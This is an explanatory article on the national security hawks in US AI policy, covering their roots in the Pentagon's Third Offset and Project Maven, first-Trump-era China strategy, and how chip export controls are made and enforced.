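# National security hawks in US AI policy: their origins and their influence under Trump and Biden

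## Who are the national security hawks, and what do they want?

National security hawks in American AI policy are the officials, advisers and legislators who believe that the United States must keep a lead over China in advanced AI and that the government should act to secure it. They include members of both parties and have held posts in the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. They are best known for the export controls the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips from Chinese buyers. Export controls are legal rules that ban the sale or transfer of a product abroad, or require a government licence for it.

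The hawks have no common organisation. Journalists, analysts and rivals use the label, not always kindly. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip designer Nvidia, said the related term "China hawk" was "a badge of shame", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated the China Hawks* (2026).

### Three camps

Three months into Trump's second term, the independent AI policy researcher Hausenloy (2025) described in UnHerd three camps competing to influence the administration. The accelerationists want AI companies left largely free to build and sell, and expect American leadership to follow. He placed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Meta and Nvidia in this camp, and judged it the strongest, partly because of its money. Big technology companies reported spending a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024. The populist right,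 whose voices include the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, distrusts the effort to build advanced AI. Some of its followers regard building superhuman minds as close to heresy, others remember what globalisation did to factory towns, and few want a cold war with China.

Hausenloy traced the national security hawks to the first Trump administration and its 2019 executive order on AI, which tied American leadership in AI to national security. In his account, the camp continued through Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, to Mike Waltz, who was national security adviser in April 2025.

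His account is sympathetic to the hawks, who he thought saw the future more clearly than the accelerationists did, and an executive order and a few names are weak evidence of a lineage. Sullivan gave stronger evidence in *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), an interview with The Wire China. He credited Trump's first team with stopping the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and said Biden's officials built on that kind of chokepoint restriction. So one policy did pass from one administration to the next, though the people behind it weren't necessarily a single group.

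The camps also overlap. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, reported on the same quarrel for the conservative Daily Signal and found a fourth group involved, a pro-family coalition worried about children, which had allied with both the populists and the national security side. On chip sales to China, the populist Bannon sounded much like Senator Josh Hawley, whom Mitchell counts with the national security side.

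### The chain of reasoning

The hawks argue that AI will shape military and economic power, and that a lead in it may compound. They see China as the main rival for that lead. They think government should act because computing power is the ingredient of AI that it can control.

When discussing military power, Buchanan often compares AI to the tank. Britain and France invented the tank late in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it in time for the Second. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he was "deathly afraid" that American companies would invent AI and other countries would learn to fight with it. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, noted that armed forces already use AI for tasks such as analysing intelligence and identifying targets. He added that China does not really separate civilian and military research,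 so a commercial breakthrough there soon reaches the army.

The claim about computing power, or compute, rests on scaling laws, which describe how models get predictably better as developers train them with more compute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked on the early research into these laws. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates them with invented round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods make any given level of ability cheaper, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so their demand for chips keeps growing.

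Buchanan says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, and in the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should shift its focus from data to computing power. His White House colleague Tarun Chhabra said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that China has gifted engineers, electricity and capital, which leaves hardware as the target. Chips are also physical objects, and Amodei reckoned that a smuggler may hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but could hardly hide a hundred billion.

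His essay also states most plainly the idea that a lead in AI may compound. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. (The more usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) If China could get the chips too, both powers would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into their military use. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them for a while. Since AI systems can help build better ones, that lead might become lasting. Amodei presented this only as a possibility. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he had a commercial as well as a strategic interest in the conclusion.

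Not every hawk relies on that step. Sullivan rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects the contest to continue indefinitely. Buchanan says the chip controls never depended on AGI, because officials could justify them by the chips' existing uses in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. A hawk who expects the lead to compound has reason to accept severe drawbacks for a few months' advantage, while one who only wants to keep useful hardware from the Chinese military has reason to weigh each control against its drawbacks. People disagree about how well either version has held up since 2022.

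### Denial and build-up

This reasoning leads to two strategies, and most hawks want some of each. Denial means keeping advanced chips, chipmaking tools and know-how from China. Build-up means speeding up American AI development and its use by the military and intelligence agencies. Hausenloy calls them "Obstruct China" and "Accelerate America".

Both appear in a speech that Sullivan gave in September 2022, a few weeks before the first big chip controls. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, supported build-up by praising the CHIPS and Science Act, a new law that put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research. On denial, he dropped the old "sliding scale" rule, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in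 advanced chips. The controls that followed were narrower than that phrase suggests. Sullivan described them as "small yard, high fence", which meant tight limits on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in the rest.

Buchanan says bluntly that denial is not enough by itself. A lead in compute "buys us time", which helps only if the country uses it. He divides the competition into making the best models, spreading them around the world, and putting them to work in defence and intelligence. Compute helps most with making the models. America could win there and still lose overall if its own military adopts them too slowly, a problem that build-up is meant to address.

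In its mild form, build-up is hard to tell from accelerationism, since both camps want quicker permits and fewer regulatory barriers. But they disagree about how large a role the state should have. Hausenloy describes hawks who would have the military develop systems jointly with companies and, at the extreme, a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence with access to the National Security Agency's data. The camps also disagree about exports. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, saw selling American technology widely as the way for America to win. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) quotes his attack on the diffusion rule, a sweeping Biden-era chip control that he said "restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world".

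Denial can extend beyond chips to trained models, by keeping secret their weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the methods used to train them. It can also include blocking distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another), which can transfer some of the original model's abilities.

People who fear losing control of AI itself, as well as losing to China, have a particular reason to prefer denial. Build-up brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to make them safe. If denial sets China further back, American developers can proceed more carefully and still stay ahead. Hausenloy noticed this pattern among officials, and observed that beating Beijing would be worth little if the United States then lost control of the AI it had built. Amodei's positions fit this pattern. He argued for tighter chip controls in 2025, and in September 2026 he called for regulation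 to slow all the leading American developers, as The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports.

The argument works only if somebody spends the extra time on caution. A company with a comfortable lead over China may still be racing another American company. Denial may also push Beijing to hurry, or to refuse talks about shared dangers. Sullivan tries to answer this last worry by pairing controls with diplomacy, and argues that a stronger America has more leverage to obtain agreements on risk. Hausenloy's most extreme obstructionists go further and would have America hold back its own superintelligence in exchange for a verifiable international deal.

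### A label that moves

In May 2026 people used the word "hawk" in a different dispute, over an executive order that Trump was about to sign. Under the order, AI companies would voluntarily show the government their new frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in computer systems, had alarmed officials. On 21 May Sacks, who had already left his White House post, called the president, and Trump shelved the order.

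White House officials then described three camps to Politico, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. Sacks wanted less regulation. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured the voluntary scheme. One official called Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, "AI hawks". The two were worried partly about China, but the remedy they wanted was tighter restrictions on American models like Mythos, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026).

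By October the camps had shifted again, and Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, placed Michael with Sacks among those wary of regulation that might slow developers down. Michael may have changed his mind. Or he may always have wanted to keep dangerous models from China without wanting a regulator over American companies, and anonymous colleagues may have described only the first position in May and only the second in the autumn.

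Talking about China doesn't make someone a hawk either. Trump shared the hawks' goal of staying ahead of China but reached the accelerationists' conclusion about how to do it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he defended shelving the order by saying that America was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

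Hawks should therefore be identified by what they support as well as what they say. A hawk wants the United States to stay ahead of China in advanced AI and backs specific government action for that purpose, even where it reduces American companies' sales or freedom. Trump in May 2026 met only the first condition. Bannon is an ally on one measure, since he has attacked chip sales to China, but his main complaint is about what AI will do to Americans. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* describes a letter he signed demanding government approval of powerful models. Amodei, who holds no public office, is also an ally. Opposition to chip sales is too broad a test by itself: *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* (Wilkins, 2026) points out that almost every lawmaker shared it by November 2026. Views on regulating American models aren't a test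 either, because hawks disagree about that.

The test also separates AI hawks from China hawks in general, whose concerns include trade and arms for Taiwan. Some people are both. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* quotes Senator Pete Ricketts calling Communist China "the greatest existential threat to America" and urging action to preserve the AI lead. Sullivan was as determined as anyone to restrict China's access to advanced chips, yet he opposed cutting economic ties with China and spent much of his time keeping channels to Beijing open. Trump did the opposite in his second term. He announced tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods, soon backed down, and later let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip that Sullivan's rules had kept from China.

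### How an export control comes about

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president lasting authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

Before BIS publishes anything, officials have to agree, or someone has to overrule them. They usually argue in the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy among departments. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all have a say, and under Biden the Treasury also had "an important voice", according to Sullivan. The process is slow. Buchanan and a few like-minded colleagues arrived in 2021 already convinced that chips mattered, but didn't get a decision until 2022. At one meeting, someone addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had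 worked out the theory but that government dealt in practice. Buchanan thinks some delay was fair because the rule would close a huge market to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Two mechanisms extend the reach of US export controls. The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may send US goods to without a licence, and several agencies jointly decide which organisations to add. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. When the US government prefers not to use that rule, it has to persuade allies to adopt their own controls, as it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to do for chipmaking tools.

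*Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how export licences are reviewed. An exporter applies to BIS. Defense, Energy and State may each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes through a formal dispute process until BIS records a result. GAO found that BIS had sometimes removed conditions from licences without consulting the departments that had agreed to them. It also found that BIS was short of staff. BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but the branch that reviews licences and writes the rules went from 217 positions to 218.

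Personal access to the president can matter as much as procedure. In 2026, Bessent pressed for months for a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips remotely. The doubts of other advisers and Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping delayed it, and Bessent got the rule only hours before he and Trump left for a summit in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

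Congress wrote the 2018 act and sets BIS's budget. Members who want tighter controls than the president does can press the Commerce Department to adopt them, or write them into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Mint describes lawmakers trying both after the Nvidia scandal of November 2026. Legislation appeals to them because it is harder to reverse. An administration can loosen a BIS rule on its own, as Trump's did for the H200, but it needs Congress to change a law.

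## Where did the belief that AI would decide military power come from?

The hawks' case for restricting chips rests partly on an older belief that AI will help decide who wins wars. In the American government, that belief developed mainly in the Pentagon. From 2014, a group of officials there led by Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that China and Russia were catching up with the American military and that AI offered the best chance of pulling ahead again. They called their effort the Third Offset.

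### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses technology to cancel a rival's advantage in numbers or position. Robert Work counted two American precedents. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield. The threat to use them became less believable once the Soviets had a comparable arsenal, because a nuclear strike on an advancing army could then have led to general nuclear war.

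In the 1970s the Pentagon invested in highly accurate conventional weapons. It combined guided bombs and missiles with stealth aircraft, better sensors and faster communications so that a smaller force could destroy Soviet tank columns well behind the front. According to *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018), the chief of the Soviet General Staff had concluded by 1984 that such weapons could have battlefield effects close to those of nuclear ones. In 1991 an American-led coalition used these weapons against Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, and won in six weeks.

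Work's version of this history is simplified. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation report, that nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "First Offset". The Soviets never invaded Western Europe, so nobody knows whether either strategy would have stopped them, and Iraq's army was much weaker than theirs. But the story helped Work persuade people because it suggested that technology had rescued the United States twice and could do so again.

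### What Work saw in China and Russia

Work was a retired Marine artillery officer who had spent most of the 2000s at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In the 1990s the centre had helped the Pentagon run war games against an imaginary enemy modelled on a rising China. He served as under secretary of the Navy in Obama's first term, then ran another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2014 he and a colleague there, Shawn Brimley, published a report on preparing for war in the "robotic age". He became deputy secretary of defense that May.

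Robert Work's main worry was guided weapons. For about 25 years, only the United States had been able to link satellites, sensors, aircraft and precision weapons into a network that could find and hit targets across an ocean. China and Russia had studied the 1991 Gulf War and spent two decades building missiles and air defences to prevent a repeat. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, warned that American forces would have to break into regions where opponents could match the density and accuracy of their long-range missile fire. He also said Ukrainian commanders fighting Russian-backed forces had told the Pentagon that concentrated artillery fire landed on them within minutes of their using a radio.

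In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Work's aide Greg Grant explained why he and Work worried about having weapons only as good as China's. A war over Taiwan would be an "away game" for the United States. China could mass its forces nearby, while American forces would have to cross the Pacific and operate from a few airfields and ports within range of Chinese missiles. If the two sides' weapons were equally good, the larger force would win, and the United States could never outnumber China there.

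That reasoning assumes that the United States must be able to win a war near China. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's aides, explained the assumption in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025). He said that American foreign policy depends on promises to defend distant allies, and that a rival that has reached military parity may try to seize territory before help arrives. Someone who wanted fewer such promises could accept Work's account of the military balance and still reject his remedy.

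Many officials did not yet accept even this account. The Obama White House wanted better relations with Beijing, and Work complained that until the end it would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary. The intelligence agencies hadn't reached a consensus either. But it helped his side's case when China began building artificial islands in the South China Sea in late 2013 and Russia seized Crimea a few months later.

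The same officials were also starting to think that China was getting hold of American technology. When China tested its J-20 stealth fighter in 2011, photographs showed a cockpit suspiciously like the American F-22's. Matt Turpin, an adviser to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the problem to Gentile and colleagues using the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. The US government had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because engineers there could have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s such a ban would have been pointless, he said, because China would be supplying the parts. One official complained that it was nearly impossible to pull ahead "if the Chinese were in the car with us". The Third Offset was mainly a strategy for building up American capabilities, but this complaint is an early form of the argument for denying China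 technology.

### Why Work settled on AI

Work spent the second half of 2014 studying how to regain an advantage. He and his aides thought of a modern military as a "battle network", with sensors that find targets, commanders who choose among them, and weapons that strike. When both sides have accurate weapons, the side that sees and fires first has the advantage. AI could sort sensor data faster than people and help commanders decide faster. Machines that steer themselves could also go where crews would probably die. Work thought hypersonic missiles were too expensive to buy in large numbers, but that cheap autonomous drones could deliver many precise strikes at once.

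He expected soldiers to work with machines, not be replaced by them. He called this "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", which Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, explained as combining the particular strengths of people and machines. Work's favourite example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter, whose software gathers data from many sensors and presents it to the pilot in a usable form. Combat teaming meant crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together.

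Work's case did not depend on AGI either. In an October 2018 interview, published in Strategic Studies Quarterly as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), he distinguished "narrow" AI, which chooses how to carry out a task a person has set, from "general" AI, which could set its own goals. He wanted narrow AI throughout the battle network and said that no commander would want a weapon that might change its own target. So Work shared the later hawks' conclusion that AI would shape military power, but not Amodei's idea that a lead in AI might compound.

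The evidence was fairly thin at the time. Robert Work relied heavily on the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Its members believed that AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point", although Work admitted that nobody could prove this scientifically. He also cited a Bank of America Merrill Lynch forecast that smart machines would perform 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%. These were reasons to run experiments, and Work did describe the first step as a test rather than a certainty.

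Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, raised two objections in 2018. First, it wasn't obvious that AI would cancel an enemy's advantages in numbers and distance, especially since a drone still has to be near the fighting. Second, AI might not give the United States a lasting advantage, because companies were doing much of the best work for civilian customers and China, unlike the Soviet Union, had access to the same commercial technology. Missile-armed ships and stealth aircraft, in which the United States already led, looked like safer investments to him.

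The second objection is serious for the hawks, because building faster won't secure a lead if China can buy or copy whatever American companies invent. Chip controls later partly addressed this problem.

Work sometimes denied that AI was the point of the Third Offset strategy. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) reports a September 2016 speech in which he said it "drives me crazy" when people reduced the strategy to AI and autonomy, because new ways of organising and fighting mattered as much. But four months earlier, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he had told an audience that the strategy was "really kind of simple at its core" and that advances in AI and autonomy would bring a new era of human-machine teaming. Hasik noticed the inconsistency and suspected that AI mattered more to the strategy than Work admitted.

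### Changing the Pentagon's mind

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort in November 2014, and Work set up two groups to push it. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together senior civilians, officers and intelligence officials every quarter. Their deputies met every other Wednesday at 8.30 a.m. as the Breakfast Club. Grant recalls Work dropping in to ask what they had "come up with to screw China today".

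Two other offices did the practical work. Ashton Carter founded the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, when he was deputy defense secretary. It adapted old weapons to new uses, for example by turning an air-defense missile into one that could sink ships, and its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Carter, by then defense secretary, also opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in Silicon Valley to buy from technology companies, with contracts that took about 60 days to write. Under one contract, five engineers from MIT built a small drone to scan a building before Navy commandos went in.

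Many officers expected the Third Offset to pass like earlier Pentagon enthusiasms. Bajraktari estimated that a third of the Breakfast Club believed in it at first, a third were curious sceptics, and a third came because someone had ordered them to. The armed services feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer ships, brigades and squadrons. Work responded partly with war games, which he hoped would let officers discover for themselves why they needed new weapons. He and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took some of the services' war-gaming money and gave it back as grants, on condition that the players share their findings.

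Work's successor, the former Boeing executive Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once and let it lapse in 2018. Gentile and colleagues found that the short-lived Third Offset produced no weapons that cancelled Chinese or Russian advantages, but they judge it a success because it changed how the Pentagon thought. In 2014, calling China a strategic competitor was almost taboo there. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, "not terrorism", as the main concern, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Grant calls the Third Offset "a competitive strategy, not a military strategy", accepting that it was never a plan for fighting a war.

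This verdict calls for caution because the RAND researchers relied heavily on interviews with the people involved, most of whom thought they had succeeded. The researchers concede that nobody can show a direct link to the 2018 strategy, and that the change might have come anyway. The best evidence for Work's influence is testimony from Elbridge Colby, a Trump appointee who worked on the strategy. Colby said the Pentagon "could not have had" the strategy without the Third Offset, but he and Work were friends from CNAS.

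### Project Maven and the Google revolt

Work wanted to show soldiers what AI could do for them. According to Grant, most of the Pentagon's AI efforts at the time were "hobby projects" that led nowhere. In April 2017 Work launched Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and Maven's software would help them pick out what mattered for the campaign against Islamic State.

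Google was one of the companies that helped. In 2018 its employees found out and many protested, saying the company should not be in "the business of war", and Google gave up the work. During the Cold War the Pentagon got its most advanced technology from government laboratories and defence contractors, who had little reason to refuse. But the Third Offset depended on companies that sold mostly to civilians around the world and could do without the Pentagon's money.

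Work accused Google of hypocrisy. The company had opened an AI centre in China, and he said that anything done there would end up with the Chinese military. The protesters had objected to helping any military make war, and they thought the company and its staff should decide whether to work with the Pentagon. Work was concerned with which country's military would benefit. After Maven, hawks had reason to ask whether American AI companies would help their own government, and on what terms.

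Maven achieved less than Work had hoped, at least at first. In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), he said it had stayed mostly in intelligence and had not reached the wider force. He said soldiers had wanted guided weapons as soon as they understood them, but it was much harder to explain how AI would make someone better at fighting.

### China's plan and the "Sputnik moment"

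Until 2017, Work's argument was mostly about missiles that China already had. That July, the Chinese government gave him evidence of its ambitions in AI by publishing a national plan to develop it. The plan called AI "the new focus of international competition" and a strategic technology that would lead the future.

The plan came when it did partly because of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind to play Go. Go is an ancient Chinese strategy game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese player Ke Jie, then the best in the world, in May 2017, two months before the plan appeared. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote later that year that the 2016 match had convinced Chinese officers that AI might one day help to plan a war. She also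 found that they had been studying American projects closely. Work's effort to escape Chinese competition had therefore probably encouraged some of that competition.

In November 2017, Work, by then out of office, told CNN that the Chinese plan was a "Sputnik moment". The Soviet satellite launch in 1957 had shocked the US government into spending heavily on science and rockets, and he wanted a similar national response, led by the White House. He was promoting a study of federal AI spending that he had written with Govini, a data company that analyses government programmes. Govini made him its chairman in 2020, so he had a commercial interest in his later warnings.

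Robert Work described China's AI plan to Strategic Studies Quarterly as a timetable for overtaking the United States. China would catch up by 2020, move ahead by 2025, and be the unchallenged world leader in AI by 2030. He said China saw this as one way to become the top military power. He thought China was already roughly equal to the United States in computer vision, machine learning and language processing.

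The plan's targets were somewhat more modest. It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to reach a world-leading position only in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also presented China as responding to others, noting that the major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security.

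American readers were right that China's ambition was serious and that Beijing wanted civilian research to serve the military, but many mistook China's stated goals for its actual capabilities. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, estimated in 2018 that China's overall AI capability was about half that of the United States. He also disputed the idea that Beijing ran China's AI development as a single effort, since local governments and private companies had their own aims and did much of the work.

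Work preferred the gloomier reading because nobody can count algorithms the way satellites counted Soviet missiles and tanks during the Cold War. An army may not learn how good its enemy's software is until the fighting starts, so he advised, "always assume you are losing the race". That may be prudent for a military planner, who would rather prepare too much than too little. But it is a poor guide to who is actually ahead, because under that rule no evidence could show that the United States had a comfortable lead.

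### Where the people went

Work stayed on under Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, until July 2017, and discussed the content of the new defence strategy with him. Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. In September 2020 he was still warning that "we may be losing the race" and wanted to set aside 1% of the defence budget, about $7 billion a year, for AI, according to Breaking Defense's *‘We May Be Losing The Race’ For AI With China*.

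Bajraktari also served under both parties. He worked for General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Obama, and then for Work. He later became chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, Trump's second national security adviser, whose staff wrote the 2017 National Security Strategy. McMaster already knew Work's project. As the Army's head of future concepts, he had attended a meeting with Work in Norfolk, Virginia, and remarked that it was the first time all the services' concept developers had sat in one room. Bajraktari later ran the staff of the NSCAI, where Work was vice-chair.

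## What did the first Trump administration begin?

The first Trump administration made rivalry with China official policy and built most of the legal tools that the hawks later used against Chinese AI. Between 2018 and 2020, its officials cut Huawei off from the world's best chip factories, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and helped keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country. They were mainly concerned about telecoms networks, sanctions and the Chinese military, and forecasts of advanced AI played little part in their decisions.

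### The end of engagement

McMaster chose Nadia Schadlow to draft the National Security Strategy, a report that Congress requires. She was deputy national security adviser for strategy and led the work through to publication, according to The Wire China's *Nadia Schadlow on Trump 2.0's National Security Strategy* (2025). In an interview with Federal Newswire, she recalled seeking advice from the NSC's senior director for Asia, from its Russia and terrorism specialists, and from the main departments. The Asia director was Matt Pottinger, a former newspaper correspondent in China who had left journalism to join the Marines.

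For decades, presidents of both parties had expected trade and membership of international institutions to make China freer and more cooperative. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017), published that December, said this premise had mostly "turned out to be false". It grouped China with Russia as "revisionist powers" and said China wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific and reorder the region in its own favour. McMaster had previewed the strategy in remarks reported by VOA (2017), saying that the United States had "vacated a lot of competitive space" and that its rivals had taken advantage.

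Earlier strategies put more emphasis on cooperation. According to a word count in War on the Rocks, those published between 1997 and 2015 used "cooperation" and "cooperate" a little over 50 times on average, and "competition" and "compete" about eight times. The 2017 strategy used the first pair 35 fewer times and the second pair 22 more times. Word counts are a crude measure, but specialists who read the text also noticed the change. In Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable*, Zack Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper saw a possible "seismic shift" in American policy towards China.

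The Pentagon followed in January 2018 with its first new defence strategy in a decade, the one Work's allies hoped he had influenced. The *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2018) accused China of using "predatory economics" to intimidate its neighbours, but described the strategy's most far-reaching aim as a military relationship with China based on "transparency and non-aggression". Colby told reporters that this was "not a strategy of confrontation" (Department of Defense, 2018).

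In February 2018 Trump approved a ten-page framework for the Indo-Pacific, which stayed secret for three years. Pottinger appears to have written it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Declassified Trump strategy aimed to challenge China, strengthen India, and defend Taiwan*. An American official told Axios that Australia deserved much of the credit, because it had understood Chinese interference in other countries' politics early on (*Newly declassified report lays out U.S. strategy in Asia*, 2021). When the government released the framework, the White House (2021) said it had guided several later plans, including one for countering China's "economic aggression". Pottinger became deputy national security adviser in 2019, and in 2026 he testified to Congress about chip sales to China.

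### What officials wrote about technology

The 2017 National Security Strategy lists eight technologies that the government should prioritise, including gene editing and nanotechnology, and AI comes last. It adds one sentence saying that the field is progressing rapidly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". Elsewhere it warns that rivals will combine AI with personal data for intelligence work, and that China is already using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty. The claim about China was exaggerated, because the country's "social credit" system was then mostly a patchwork of blacklists and local trials.

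The passages on how China obtained technology mattered more for later policy. The White House said that competitors such as China stole intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also objected to "largely legitimate, legal transfers and relationships" that gave rivals access to American experts and chip factories. Pentagon officials had made the same complaint a few years earlier, and addressing it meant denying rivals technology as well as building up American capabilities. Trump's officials promised tighter screening of foreign investment and said they would consider limiting visas for science students from certain countries. Matt Turpin, one of the Pentagon officials who had raised the problem, joined the NSC as its director for China in 2018.

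The Pentagon promised to "invest broadly" in military uses of AI. It also accepted, as Hasik did that year, that America's rivals would get much of the same commercial technology.

Pottinger's framework, a National Security Council document, was blunter. It warned that China sought to dominate AI and other advanced technologies and "harness them in the service of authoritarianism". So at least some of Trump's advisers already regarded Chinese leadership in AI as a threat in early 2018. But C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018) reported that although AI had become an official national priority, the administration's plan for it was unclear.

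### The 2019 order on AI

Something like a plan came thirteen months later, when Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. Hausenloy dates the hawks' origins to this order. Its opening paragraph calls American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. The order does not name China, but China was plainly among the "strategic competitors" it mentions.

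Most of the order concerns research and regulation at home, and accelerationists could have supported nearly all of that part. Trump told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and to budget an "appropriate" amount for it, without setting a sum. He also told them to give researchers better access to federal data and computing, train more workers, and look for ways to reduce barriers to using AI.

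The hawkish part of the order is section 8, which gave the national security adviser, then John Bolton, 120 days to organise a plan for protecting America's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump allowed him to classify the plan, so outsiders cannot easily tell what came of it. The order does not mention chips. It aims to give American researchers more computing power, but has nothing about keeping it from anyone else.

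Agencies were slow to carry out the public parts. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements from this order, a second Trump order on the government's own use of AI, and a related act of Congress. In late 2022 they could confirm that agencies had met fewer than 40% of them. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to file plans for regulating AI had not done so. The study relied on public documents, so it may have missed unpublished work. Biden had been president for nearly two years by then, but the delays began under Trump, whose budget office had 180 days to issue guidance for those plans and took 21 months.

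Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership. The first administration achieved less of a build-up than it announced, if build-up means getting the government to adopt AI quickly.

### New powers from Congress

Efforts to deny China technology went further, partly because Congress moved sooner than the White House. In August 2018 Trump signed a National Defense Authorization Act that contained two important laws and also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

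The first was the Export Control Reform Act. It replaced the emergency powers presidents had relied on for most of the previous two decades, after the old law lapsed. It also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. That November, BIS asked for public comment on fourteen broad categories of technology, including AI. Companies and universities warned that sweeping controls would damage American research, and BIS moved cautiously. Its main control on AI itself, in January 2020, covered only a narrow type of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images.

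The second law strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Previously the committee could generally examine only deals that gave a foreigner control. A Chinese fund could therefore buy a small stake in a start-up, take a seat on its board and learn about its technology without review. The new law let the committee examine such minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data. AI was part of this debate. Carter's Silicon Valley office had warned in 2017 that Chinese investors were putting money into American start-ups in AI and related fields.

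### Huawei and the goods made abroad

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, on the Entity List. Officials said Huawei had violated American sanctions on Iran. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, experts believed the officials also wanted to weaken the company more generally. Huawei was selling equipment for 5G mobile networks around the world, and American officials feared that Chinese spies or saboteurs could exploit it.

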